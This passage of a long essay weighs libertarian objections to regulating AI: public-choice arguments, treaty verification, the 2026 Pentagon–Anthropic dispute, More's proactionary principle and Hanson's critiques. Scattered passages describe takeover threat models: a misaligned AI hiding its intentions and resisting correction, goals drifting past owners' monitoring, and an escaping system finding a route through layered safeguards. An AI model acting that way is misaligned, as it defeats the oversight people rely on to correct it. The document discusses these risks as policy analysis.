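Another reply is that inspectors can check compliance without learning much else. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, vehicles leaving former missile factories without entering the factories. Engineers hope to build AI chips that can prove they aren't training a forbidden model without revealing anything about their owner's data. In 2024 Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that developing versions that could withstand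 a hostile state would take two to five years. A year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, so their plan begins with on-site inspectors. Bostrom suggests a further protection called "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before anyone can see the data.

These methods limit what officials know more than what they can do. MIRI's draft lists remote deactivation as a possible feature of monitored chips, so the Executive Council might be able to switch off data centres in any member country. The Council could use that power against a country that refused inspections, or threaten to use it in an unrelated dispute.

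The last reply is that uncontrolled AI would allow mass surveillance anyway. Bostrom's freedom tag depends on AI, because no state could employ enough people to watch everyone all day. Scher and colleagues say their agreement could help authoritarian governments, but think the present race is a greater danger, partly because whoever controlled a superintelligence might be able to rule everyone else. The reply is weaker as an argument about surveillance alone, because the agreement would leave today's models running and encourage specialised AI, which could include software that looks for suspicious behaviour on video. The agreement might stop governments from getting much better surveillance tools, but Bostrom thought in 2019 that something like the freedom tag might soon be affordable without them.

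## The objection that governments are no more trustworthy on AI

Under a treaty like MIRI's, governments would appoint the inspectors and enforce the limits on computing power. Libertarians normally expect officials with that much power to favour well-connected firms and neglect harms that occur after they leave office. Critics accuse libertarians who make an exception for AI of forgetting this.

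A reader of Astral Codex Ten raised this objection to Scott Alexander's defence of California's SB 1047. The reader wrote that Alexander was assuming officials would keep updating the bill's rules as companies got better at training models, which seemed at odds with what he had written at length about other regulators. The reader also wanted him to consider how often rules strangle an industry. *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about an essay by the economist, contains a milder complaint. The poster didn't know whether Cochrane was right, but thought it harmful to promote regulation without answering critics who describe the failures of the regulatory state.

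### Tabarrok on what governments want

In "AI Regulation is Unsafe", Maxwell Tabarrok argues that governments are poorly suited to managing either misuse, in which people use AI as a dangerous tool, or misalignment, in which an AI acts against human interests.

His reasoning comes from public choice theory. Thousands of officials, each mostly looking after their own welfare, make a government's decisions. Most of the harm from human extinction would fall on foreigners and on people living after the next election, so he expects officials to ignore it. He cites public debt and climate change as evidence. Governments leave trillions of dollars of costs to future generations, who have little influence on the next vote, and they spend billions subsidising fossil fuels rather than taxing carbon.

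Governments have strong reasons to want AI for their armies, predictive policing and propaganda. Tabarrok compares this with nuclear technology, where states regulated the civilian industry so strictly that it stagnated, while racing each other to build the most dangerous weapons in history. He expects AI laws to work the same way. He argues that even if a law slowed AI overall, the most dystopian uses would gain ground relative to everything else. This directly answers RobertM's view that delay is the main benefit of regulation.

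The comparison with debt and climate change is weaker than it looks. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so about 96% of the deaths in an extinction would be foreign, but the American government would still lose all its voters. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, a 1% risk of extinction costs Americans alone about $34 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. An official who cared only about Americans would therefore have ample reason to act, if other countries' AI projects didn't make the sacrifice pointless.

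The argument about terms of office depends on when the danger arrives. If superintelligence is thirty years away, today's politicians can leave it to their successors. But the AI Futures Project's median forecasts put the full automation of coding between 2027 and 2030, when many of those politicians will still be in office. So far most officials seem to doubt such forecasts, and those who do will behave as Tabarrok predicts.

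### Laws that end up serving other purposes

Tabarrok accepts that campaigners can sometimes change what governments want, but argues that even a successful campaign can have the opposite of its intended effect. When Sam Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023, Senator Blumenthal quoted his old warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. Tabarrok quotes Mowshowitz's summary of a hearing that year, in which one senator asked about royalties for local news and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks.

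Tabarrok thinks AI campaigners could achieve at most what the environmental movement achieved in the 1970s. That movement won the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies review the environmental effects of their decisions and often obstructs the government itself. By his account, oil and gas projects and highways now have exemptions that solar farms, wind farms and high-speed railways lack, so the law hinders the move away from fossil fuels. He expects AI proposals that rely on permits to backfire in the same way.

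NEPA is an awkward example for both sides. It could encourage someone who mainly wants delay, because one campaign produced a law that has slowed construction for half a century. But established industries got the exemptions. An AI equivalent would be a permit system that held back universities and startups while the largest companies and the armed forces carried on, which is the "selective pause" that Kokotajlo feared. Mowshowitz, at least, knows this history, since he founded a think tank partly to change American environmental review.

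### Whether companies would do better

Kokotajlo complained that Tabarrok had not engaged with the case for regulation, whose supporters, including Yudkowsky, already know that regulation often goes wrong or ends in regulatory capture. This answers the accusation that they have forgotten this, but leaves open whether worlds without regulation are more doomed, as Kokotajlo believes.

Tabarrok gave the example of the retiring farmer in reply to a commenter called cousin_it, who thought firms were at least as short-sighted as politicians. Cousin_it answered that Tabarrok's argument would make democracy pointless for every purpose, because representatives who follow only self-interest will sell themselves to the highest bidder. In cousin_it's view, democracy works to the extent that voters choose people who represent their interests, which last longer than a term of office.

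Seth Herd, another commenter, added that few people in government understood the argument about extinction, so nobody had yet seen how officials would respond to it. He noted that even selfish officials have children and grandchildren. But he largely shared Tabarrok's worry about the result. He thought the companies then leading the race seemed fairly well-intentioned, and that regulation might change who led.

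Competition gives companies a reason to neglect safety even when their managers mean well. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that pressure to move quickly can lead firms to underinvest in safety, and that markets handle risks to whole societies badly. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Tabarrok can accept all this because he concedes that private incentives are far from perfect, but he claims that officials would make them worse.

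Part of that claim depends on who builds the military's AI. If an army trains its own models, a law that binds only companies will give the army a relative advantage, as Tabarrok says. But the Pentagon currently buys its most capable models from the same companies that sell chatbots to the public, so a limit on the computing companies may use for training would hold back the Pentagon's suppliers too. The military would still gain an advantage if the law exempted models made for the armed forces, or if the state started its own project. A commenter called quetzal_rainbow concluded that people who fear bad government work on AI should want a law forbidding it.

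### Ngo's argument about 10% and 80%

Richard Ngo, the critic in the 2024 debate, thought that strict regulation might itself cause an existential catastrophe. He concluded that people who put p(doom) at 10% were no longer natural allies of people above 80%, who want rules strict enough to remove nearly all of the danger. Ngo couldn't say how likely such rules were to lead to a totalitarian state or to officials botching alignment, but he thought the chance was plausibly high enough to divide the two groups. His objection does not depend on governments being worse than companies in general.

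Suppose a strict law removes nine-tenths of the risk from AI but adds a 10-point risk of permanent tyranny or botched alignment. For someone whose p(doom) is 80%, the total risk falls to 18% (8 points of remaining AI risk plus the 10 new ones). For someone whose p(doom) is 10%, it rises to 11%. The law is worthwhile only for people whose p(doom) is above about 11%. In Drake Thomas's example, a pessimist turned down a law because of the government it might create. Here, two people reach opposite conclusions about a law even though they agree about the government and how well the law works.

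Kokotajlo asked Ngo to name rules that the most worried people were seriously advocating and that had a significant chance of leading to totalitarianism or incompetent alignment. That was a fair question in 2024, but MIRI's 2025 draft treaty is now a candidate, since it has no end date and would restrict research as well as hardware. It is a candidate only for the totalitarianism risk, because officials wouldn't have to align anything during a halt. The fear of state incompetence applies much more to a national AGI project, or to the United Nations project that Kokotajlo himself proposed as the strictest option.

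Ngo also said he had seen almost no writing on how capture could increase existential risk. Some exists, but it comes from people who expect strict rules to do harm. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* is a set of very short stories about rules that backfire. Its author made some of the stories mutually exclusive and did not expect them all to come true, but strongly expected several of the mechanisms to appear if governments passed heavy regulation.

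Scott Garrabrant's advice that pessimists should avoid messing anything up, which Ngo quoted, is about "big unilateral risk-seeking actions". A statute needs a legislative majority and a treaty needs several countries, so neither is a clear case of a unilateral gamble. MIRI's old plan, in which one team would build an AI able to stop everyone else from building one, is a much clearer example. LessWrong users call such a step a "pivotal act", and Rudi C complained in the same discussion that many of them still favoured it. Garrabrant's advice does apply to some forms of enforcement, such as a few countries bombing a data centre in a country that never signed the treaty.

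Wei Dai replied to Rudi C that AGI itself raises the risk of totalitarianism. If so, the example should count only the risk that the law adds, not the full 10 points. If unregulated AI would bring a 6-point risk of tyranny anyway and the law raises it to 10, the law adds 4 points and is worthwhile for anyone whose p(doom) is above about 4.5%. The person with a p(doom) of 10% would then support it, because the total risk falls from 16% to 11%.

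Nobody has good evidence for either the 6 or the 10. The commenter RussellThor described a belief that the Soviet Union, which collapsed with 1970s technology, would have survived with 2020 computers, but had not seen a detailed argument for it. Dai doubted it, because China still runs a market economy and, as far as he knew, nobody was even advocating a centrally planned economy run by modern computers. Rudi C thought that AGI might also strengthen individuals against the state, if it made attack easier than defence. That would reduce one danger by increasing another, since a world where individuals can defeat armies is close to Bostrom's vulnerable world.

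### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Early in 2026 the American government gave both sides new evidence. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon banned using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or to decide on its own to kill people. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to an account published by the Hoover Institution, Anthropic agreed to drop many of its other restrictions but kept these two, and after months of argument the Pentagon threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk".

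Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, carried out the threat. Rob Wiblin (2026) of 80,000 Hours says the government had previously used this label only for foreign adversaries. The label bars a company from federal contracts and can cut it off from other firms that do business with the government. According to WBUR, a Boston radio station, the military reportedly used Anthropic's AI in its air attack on Iran the day after the Pentagon applied the label. Officials would probably not have relied on Claude for the attack if they thought it endangered national security.

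The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the dispute to make another charge of inconsistency, writing on Twitter that everybody who had wanted the government to control AI was now against it. Wiblin, who has for years called for more oversight of AI, answered that people can care about what a government does with its power as well as how much it has. Someone who wants a fire chief to have the power to close streets in an emergency can still object when the chief demands bribes to let people through.

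This is logically right, and Andreessen's charge fails. But the example also supports Tabarrok's argument, because campaigners who win the fire chief new powers can't choose the next chief. So do Wiblin's other observations. Wiblin argues that if officials had feared AI companies were building something as dangerous as a private nuclear weapon, they would have acted on the whole industry and asked Congress for legislation. Instead they punished one company, Anthropic, over contract terms, then accepted from OpenAI the same termination conditions they had called intolerable. That looks much like the government Tabarrok described, which wants AI for military uses and pays little attention to extinction.

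Public opinion didn't prevent it. A YouGov/Economist poll that Wiblin cites found Americans nearly twice as likely to support companies' limits on military use as to say that the military should use AI however it wants. This counts slightly against cousin_it's defence of democracy, though one decision about one supplier is a harsh test.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, Alexander argued that a company owes the state obedience to its laws and nothing more, a position that suits a libertarian. If officials found a law that compelled Anthropic to help, it should obey, or disobey openly and accept the punishment. Until then it could follow its conscience. He even thought that compelling the company under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, would be less bad than the supply-chain label. On this view, someone can want a statute limiting AI training and still object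 when officials threaten a company without legal authority.

### Patel's warning about vague powers

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thought the dispute should make people more wary of asking for laws. In *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026), an essay he read aloud on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called the AI safety community naive for urging regulation, and Anthropic especially naive. Anthropic had opposed a moratorium on state AI laws and compared the rules it expected for the most advanced systems to those for nuclear energy and finance.

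Patel thinks terms in safety law such as "catastrophic risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk" are so open to interpretation that they amount to "a fully loaded bazooka" for a future leader who wants more power. Such a leader could call a model manipulative for telling users that the government's tariffs were a mistake, a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance, or an autonomy risk for refusing an order on moral grounds. Patel points out that officials had already stretched laws that have nothing to do with AI. Congress passed the supply-chain provision in 2018 to keep parts made by the Chinese company Huawei out of American weapons, and meant the Defense Production Act to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running. He also notes that the National Security Agency used the 2001 Patriot Act to justify collecting Americans' phone records,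 under a secret court order.

The same facts weaken Patel's conclusion. The Pentagon didn't need an AI safety law to threaten Anthropic, so the absence of one protected nobody. Patel himself mentions that a president can also harass a company through permits for power stations, antitrust cases, or contracts with its chip suppliers. He could reply that an AI law would add to these powers, but whether it would depends on the wording. New York's RAISE Act counts only mass casualties or enormous damage as critical harm, which would not include an opinion about tariffs. Its ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable" risk of such harm gives officials more discretion, and a licence that depends on an agency's view of a model's values would give them a great deal.

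A cap on training compute is harder to use against dissent than a detailed safety review, because the number of operations used in training doesn't depend on a model's opinions. Somebody who takes Patel's warning seriously could therefore prefer a blunt cap. Officials could still abuse it by exempting their friends.

Patel would regulate destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws restricting what the government may do with AI. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, had taken a similar position. It argued that centralising power in the name of safety could undo the gains of the Enlightenment, and favoured rules for high-risk applications along with support for open-source models. For libertarians who make an exception for AI, rules on use have two drawbacks. They cover many more people than a limit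 on a few laboratories, and they do nothing about a misaligned system that causes a disaster before anyone has put it to use.

Patel doesn't think that leaving AI unregulated would keep people free. He estimates what it would cost for AI to watch the 100 million or so security cameras in the United States. He assumes that a model checks one frame from each camera every ten seconds, and that each frame takes 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process data) at 10 cents per million tokens. That comes to about $30 billion a year. If prices keep falling tenfold each year, as he assumes, the bill would be about $3 million by 2030. The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the footage and acting on it, so the total would be higher. The estimate still supports Dai, since the price falls whether or not anyone regulates AI. Patel also expects open models to match today's best within about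 a year, so a company that refused to help with surveillance would only delay a government until then.

He admits that some regulation is probably inevitable, that coordination could reduce some of the risks, and that he doesn't know how to design an agency that wouldn't tempt a government to seize control. He changed his mind several times while working on the essay. He disagrees with people who want much stronger state control because he expects many companies to compete at every stage of the industry. If one company alone could build robot armies and superhuman hackers and might take over the world, he agrees that it should not be private. Yudkowsky has expected something like that since the 1990s, except that the AI would take over rather than the company, so much of their disagreement is the old one about how suddenly AI will improve.

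### Voluntary promises

While the Pentagon was pressing one company, the White House declined to impose binding rules on the rest. On 14 September 2026 the Axios story "Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs" reported that President Trump had rejected AI guardrails. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press story "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development", the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name somebody to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

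Barnett had expected governments to overregulate AI as they overregulate other frightening inventions, but the federal government has so far done the reverse. This is poor evidence for the usual libertarian fear that officials will stifle a new technology, and it fits Tabarrok's prediction better. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that many policymakers since 2022 have believed that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI, because they fear that a rival power will get there first. Abiri concludes that stronger rules are needed, whereas Tabarrok would expect no worthwhile rules to result.

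To holders of the exception, the accord confirms that companies will not face strong limits unless campaigners win them. It also makes their task look harder, because they need a government that will pass a binding limit and apply it even to companies it likes. In 2026 the White House punished a company it disliked and asked the others for promises. A libertarian might prefer the accord to a licensing agency because it creates no new legal power. But companies that depend on federal contracts and permits may not feel free to refuse a president, and without a published rule, they have nothing to appeal to if he changes his mind. Mowshowitz had made the same complaint about the White House's informal veto over Anthropic's Mythos model.

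### Limits on the state's own AI

Some proposals would prepare governments for AI without requiring much trust in them. Winter and Bullock would avoid overregulation in the short term while building up officials' ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Ball told Wiblin in an interview that he also prefers to wait until a problem takes shape. He worries that early rules are hard to undo and could cause the outcomes they are meant to prevent. He opposed SB 1047 on such grounds but supports its narrower successor, SB 53. Waiting is reasonable if AI gives warning before it becomes dangerous, but Kokotajlo says a misaligned AI might hide its intentions, in which case the need for regulation would become clear too late.

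LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* is about the government's own use of AI. It argues that Congress can't foresee every choice that goes into a government system, and that relying on the executive's good faith would be unwise. It proposes that Congress list protected areas of government where the executive would need congressional approval to deploy AI. If domestic surveillance had been on the list, the Pentagon would have needed a vote before using Claude or any competitor's model for it, and the limit would not have depended on one company's willingness to lose its contracts. Tabarrok would expect legislators to approve whatever helped their own party, and a president with a loyal majority might get every vote he asked for, though he would have to ask in public.

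## The objection that the same reasoning would stop any new technology

Another objection to the AI exception would apply even if governments were honest and competent. People who want to restrict a technology usually believe its dangers are exceptional, so critics say that a rule allowing an exception for AI would also have allowed one for nuclear power, genetic engineering or nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines molecule by molecule. Several of these critics were on the Extropians' mailing list with Yudkowsky in the 1990s.

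### More's proactionary principle

Max More wrote *The Proactionary Principle* after a 2004 Extropy Institute conference to answer this kind of reasoning. He objected to the precautionary principle, which has influenced many environmental treaties. Under the Wingspread Declaration's version, people should take precautions against a possible harm even before scientists have established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. More argued that followers of this principle imagine the worst about a new technology and assume that doing without it has no drawbacks. He thought the principle would have stopped chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays.

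Max More put the burden of proof on people who propose restrictions. He wanted them to count the benefits a restriction would prevent and to address proven threats before hypothetical ones. He thought they should consider a restriction only if the danger was both severe and reasonably probable, and should then keep it proportionate.

More's principle doesn't rule out every limit on AI. When people have to choose between restrictions, it gives priority to irreversible harms over temporary ones, immediate threats over distant ones, and more certain threats over less certain ones. Extinction is irreversible, but nobody has seen a machine come close to causing it. Someone could therefore accept the whole principle and still support a pause if they thought extinction was likely enough.

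The burden of proof matters here because no company can show that a superintelligence would be safe, and Yudkowsky cannot run an experiment to show that it would kill everyone. The work would therefore stop under the Wingspread rule, while under More's rule it would continue. More's rule works well when failures are small, because each one adds to the evidence. But if the first clear proof of danger is the disaster itself, nobody can meet More's standard in time to prevent it.

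More applied his principle to AI in a 2023 essay, and a fellow futurist, Wood (2023), replied in *The rise of AI*. More had borrowed a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, such as that the AI is uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. Multiplying eight probabilities gives a small number unless each is high. If each condition has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all eight hold is 0.4%. At 80% it is 17%, and at 90% it is 43%. Wood objected that AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, so people should add up the probabilities of separate disasters.

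In a comment, More conceded part of this. He wrote that he had been uneasy about multiplying and that adding made sense for the whole range of AI risks, but that he was discussing only the scenario in which AI kills everyone.

They also disagreed about trial and error. Wood would let people make mistakes that cause local "harm" and learn from them, but not mistakes that could cause global "ruin". More replied that his essay did include safety measures, because it proposed holding developers accountable through existing liability law, product recalls and insurance. He opposed a central department of AI. He gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the classic example of an agency whose incentives make it harmful, and recommended the work of Gordon Tullock, one of the founders of public choice. Yudkowsky shares More's opinion of nuclear regulation, so they disagree about whether AI belongs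 in the same category as reactors. More's remedies also have a gap, since liability cannot be enforced after extinction. Hanson's foom liability tries to narrow this gap by charging companies for near misses.

In 2024 the computer scientist Perry Metzger, another early member of the list, became chairman of Alliance for the Future, a group that campaigned against restrictive AI laws.

### Hanson on the fear of change

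In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that people should usually wait for a problem to appear in substantial form before working on it, because they will have more resources later. He accepts that exceptions are possible, and says the case for early work on AI "comes down to arguments that this is an exception."

He finds those arguments weak. In a 2023 essay, quoted at length in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he attributes much of the fear to prejudice against a metal mind and to plain fear of change, which grows because nobody knows what future AIs will be like. He puts the chance of a sudden AI takeover at much less than 1%. A takeover would require a single project to find an extraordinarily powerful way for an AI to improve itself across many kinds of task, and to keep that method secret. The AI would also have to become an agent with its own goals, those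 goals would have to change radically, and its owners would have to miss the change while testing and monitoring a very profitable product.

Hanson's conditions, like More's eight, may not be independent. One reader pointed out that an AI able to improve itself would probably make advances that were both sudden and broad, so Hanson should not count these as two separate rare features. Another thought he had left out the most dangerous near-term case, an AI that is more than a tool but less than an independent agent. If ordered to weaken an enemy country during a crisis, such a system might follow its instructions literally and disable power plants and dams within hours, and the enemy might retaliate in kind. That is a good reason to worry about AI, but a weaker reason to make it an exception to libertarian principles, since the survivors could still learn from the disaster.

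Hanson made the charge most directly in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that nobody can predict what a mind will want once it leaves the conditions that shaped it, and give the example that evolution left humans with a taste for artificial sweeteners. Hanson replies that this argument proves far too much, because culture and natural selection will also change human descendants, and people today cannot predict what those descendants will want. By the same logic, people should fear and prevent any descendants who change and become more powerful than everyone else.

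Some people told Hanson that AI might change faster than human descendants would, or that human desires are harder to change than an AI's. He thought culture already changes people's values quickly, and doubted that clock time was the right measure for creatures that think fast. He also suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares underrate culture compared with DNA.

Hanson's criticism works against the claim that unpredictable values are enough to make a successor deadly, but the book also relies on a gap in power. Human generations overlap, depend on each other and have similar abilities, so no generation of children has been able to kill all its parents in a week. Someone who accepts Hanson's comparison could resolve the inconsistency by becoming calmer about AI, as he would like, or by worrying more about what human descendants will value.

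In the discussion under a copy of the review, one reader argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolved minds detect useful things by crude signs that new products can imitate. On this view, developers could foresee many similar failures in AI and avoid them. Another reader answered that this wouldn't have predicted chess, monasticism or the peacock's tail. A third quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AIs to dogs, which breeders have made friendly by controlling which ones reproduce. The comparison is fair for now because people still decide which AIs to build and release, but it would weaken if AIs did most of the work of designing their successors.

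### The reunion debate of 2026

On 9 January 2026 More, Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More met online to argue about AI, decades after they first discussed it on the Extropians' mailing list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the meeting. Its writer says he belongs to the transhumanist camp.

More argued, as he had in his reply to Bill Joy, that doing without the technology is also deadly, because everyone alive is dying of aging and AGI could help. The transhumanists defended the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which several imperfect safeguards cover each other's holes. If each of five independent safeguards misses one failure in ten, only one in 100,000 gets past all five. Aircraft are safe largely for this reason. But the calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A system trying to escape would look for a route through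 all five, so their failures would no longer be independent.

Yudkowsky defended a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. He said he would call the result a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war. The participants also discussed a half-joking "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The transhumanists proposed a "technological immune system" of defences such as vaccines, instead of total control. The "law" supports critics of the AI exception because it applies to biology and chemistry as much as to AI, so anyone who believes it should want limits on far more than one technology.

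When the discussion turned to aligning AI with human values, Vita-More said that the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades, and that "We're not aligned." Friends and societies manage without being aligned because no person is strong enough to ignore all the others, but a superintelligence might be.

Yudkowsky objected to building a superintelligence as a "black box" whose inner workings nobody can inspect. According to a summary by Stellar Moments (2026), More asked whether the disaster was specific to today's methods, and Yudkowsky's case covered any black-box approach. His exception is narrower than a ban on new minds because it leaves room for a method that people understand. The Mindplex writer replied that all sufficiently complex systems, including other people, are black boxes to some degree.

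The reunion left out some early associates who don't fit either camp. Michael Vassar, president of the Singularity Institute around 2010, puts p(doom) in the tens of percents by 2050, yet condemns the people who campaign for a pause. In the 2026 interview *Michael Vassar Says Rationalists Are DOOMING the World*, Shapira records him as having "a hard stance against the people" and a "soft stance against the idea." He thinks people turn AI into a political issue out of weakness and cowardice. That judgment of the campaigners' character doesn't show that a pause would fail.

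### "Except for AI" or "except where one error could end everything"

The critics' charge of special pleading can be tested against how members of the community have judged other technologies. The charge holds if they make an exception to their libertarian views only for AI, the technology they happen to study, but not if they follow a general rule of making one wherever a single error could end humanity.

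In *Raised in Technophilia*, an essay written 15 years before his article in TIME, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls his father saying that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry if it had existed a century earlier. He grew up thinking of people who wanted to regulate nuclear power "into oblivion" as the bad guys. On medicines, he cited an estimate that the FDA's longer approval process prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes between 20,000 and 120,000. One reader replied that this left out the useless and dangerous products that nobody tries to sell because the FDA exists.

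Nanotechnology first shook this outlook, in 1997 or 1998. Other enthusiasts were saying that defence against molecular weapons would be easy, but Yudkowsky noticed that offence had beaten defence since 1945, and he realised that the survival of intelligent life was at risk. In the comments he added that he had noticed engineered plagues next, and that neither nuclear weapons nor armed robots had struck him as likely to kill everybody. He was recalling events from ten years earlier, but he had no AI treaty to defend when he wrote this. So he did not invent his exception for AI, and he applied it selectively enough to leave out even nuclear weapons.

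He was much less consistent about what should follow. He decided to go "full steam ahead on AI, so as to develop it before nanotechnology", instead of asking for limits on nanotechnology. He had planned to do this anyway, and he later called it a mistake.

Other people did ask whether governments should limit nanotechnology. Phoenix raised the question in *Can we have some regulation of nanotech*, on the website of the Foresight Institute, which promotes the field. He did so because mature nanotechnology would be far more powerful than anything governments had regulated before. In a later round of the debate, summarised in Foresight Institute's *Nanotech regulation*, he argued that short-term regulation would allow time to prepare defences, education and social systems. Another participant thought even imperfect rules could prevent an arms race. RobertM and Grace later made similar arguments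 about AI.

Libertarians' complaints about nanotechnology rules also resembled those now made about AI. In *Minimizing the harm of nanotech regulation*, Peter (2007), a blogger who calls himself somewhat libertarian, predicted that dangerous products such as weapons would be the official reason for strict rules, which existing manufacturers would then use to stop ordinary goods from becoming as cheap as software. The critics are correct that the reasoning behind the AI exception has come up before, but nanotechnology never became powerful enough to show who was right.

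Research on dangerous pathogens is a better test because it already exists. Some rationalists and effective altruists who think drug approval is far too strict also want governments to restrict experiments that make viruses deadlier or more contagious. In Alexander's 2012 survey of LessWrong readers, more chose an engineered pandemic than AI as the most likely catastrophe. These views support the idea that they are applying a general rule rather than making a special exception for AI, but pandemics don't fit the rule exactly. A pandemic that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million survivors, so it would not end humanity. People who want these limits seem to be using a looser rule, something like "except where the damage would be enormous and nobody could undo it."

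A looser test covers more technologies, which strengthens the critics' objection, but even the strict version needs a threshold. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, asked him how improbable an extinction would have to be before he ignored it. The thread contains no answer. By the highest estimate Yudkowsky cited, the FDA causes 115,000 more casualties a year than it prevents. If all of these were deaths, a technology with a yearly chance of about 1 in 70,000 of killing everyone would kill as many people per year on average, and almost anyone can imagine a story in which some invention is that dangerous. Without a stated threshold and some standard of evidence, the argument that "one error could end everything" could justify a ban on nearly anything.

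Some writers have tried to state a general rule instead of a list of exceptions. Nielsen (2024) describes differential technological development, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002, as slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that improve safety. This rule covers synthetic biology as well as superintelligence, but it leaves officials more to decide than an extinction threshold would, which a libertarian may consider worse.

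### Why each side calls the other's comparisons arbitrary

More and Hanson compare AI with earlier inventions, which gives them thousands of examples to support their view that alarm about new technology is usually exaggerated. People who make an exception for AI reply that none of those inventions could think, so the number of examples doesn't help. They prefer to compare superintelligence with the arrival of a more capable species. Critics of the exception reply that this comparison assumes an AI would be a rival rather than a tool, which is what it is supposed to prove.

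The historical argument also depends on which inventions are chosen, since caution looks foolish if the examples are vaccines, anaesthetics and railways, but wise if they are asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Any list of past technologies can include only those that humanity survived, because otherwise nobody would be left to write it. One of Yudkowsky's readers added that the record cannot reflect how destructive technology has become, since an unsafe steam engine in 1800 might have killed only dozens of people.

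*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that forecasts that look more than a decade ahead and depend on several assumptions concern things people cannot know, even in theory. It recommends setting extinction aside and concentrating on nearer harms. But if the risk is unknowable, that undermines Hanson's estimate of "much less than one percent" as much as Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

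Comparing what makes mistakes hard to correct is more useful than arguing over which list is right. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb tested in 1954, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, but the survivors could work out what had gone wrong. A mistake with an engineered virus would be harder to correct, because the virus spreads by itself. A misaligned superintelligence would be harder still, because it might hide the fault, as Kokotajlo warned, and resist attempts to fix it.

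These differences affect how safely people can rely on trial and error, so making an exception for AI isn't arbitrary, but they don't show that such a system is likely. John Clark was on a mailing list with Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in the late 1990s. Clark's *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong* (2025) approvingly quotes Goertzel's remark that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause extinction, but that going from uncertainty to "everybody dies" is a failure of imagination.

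Defenders of the exception don't need certainty, however. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes its title as a slogan for the principle that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. The principle is sound, but taking a risk seriously can mean funding research or testing. A worldwide ban needs stronger evidence, because it would harm people if the danger is imaginary.

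### Bostrom's worry about overshooting

In November 2023 Bostrom told the British website UnHerd that alarm about AI might go too far. He still thought there was too little concern, but he saw a small but growing chance that fear would stop people from ever developing AGI, which he considered a tragedy. If a permanent ban is possible, the risk of irreversible harm is also a reason against making AI an exception to libertarian views, because stopping could be an error nobody could correct.

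Opponents of AI limits took the interview as a sign that Bostrom had come over to their side. Mowshowitz replied in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* that about four-fifths of it dealt with the dangers of AI. By his account, Bostrom's main points were that never building AGI would be tragic, that people might now overshoot, that Bostrom regretted concentrating only on risk, and that AGI could help prevent disasters from biology or nanotechnology. Mowshowitz thought nearly everyone worried about AI already accepted all of these except the regret, which puzzled him.

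The point about other disasters resembles Yudkowsky's old reason for hurrying to build AI. Suppose synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI each carry a 10% risk of extinction. Facing all three gives a 27% chance of disaster, but if AI comes first and removes the other two dangers, the chance is 10%. This advantage shrinks if hurrying makes AI more dangerous, and building AI first becomes the worse choice once its own risk passes 27%. Mowshowitz expected the AI of the next few years to increase the other dangers. He also thought it would be decades before he worried more about nanotechnology or synthetic biology than about nuclear war.

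He also doubted that a ban would last forever. Assuming AGI is not very hard to build and civilisation survives the next few decades, he put the chance of never building it at between 1% and 10%. One of his readers argued that people who are too cautious have a thousand years to change their minds, while people who are not cautious enough may have no chance to. This is persuasive if governments can lift a ban as easily as they impose one, but libertarians have argued for decades that they can't.

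Mowshowitz would accept a risk of extinction of more than 2% but far less than 50% if the only alternative were never building AGI. He would prefer a middle course that stops only the dangerous systems, though he admitted that nobody knew how to achieve one and that regulators often do exactly the wrong thing. He argued that anyone who isn't risking an overreaction is doing too little. He expected that in most futures where humanity survives and he is still writing, he would at some point complain that many AI rules went too far.
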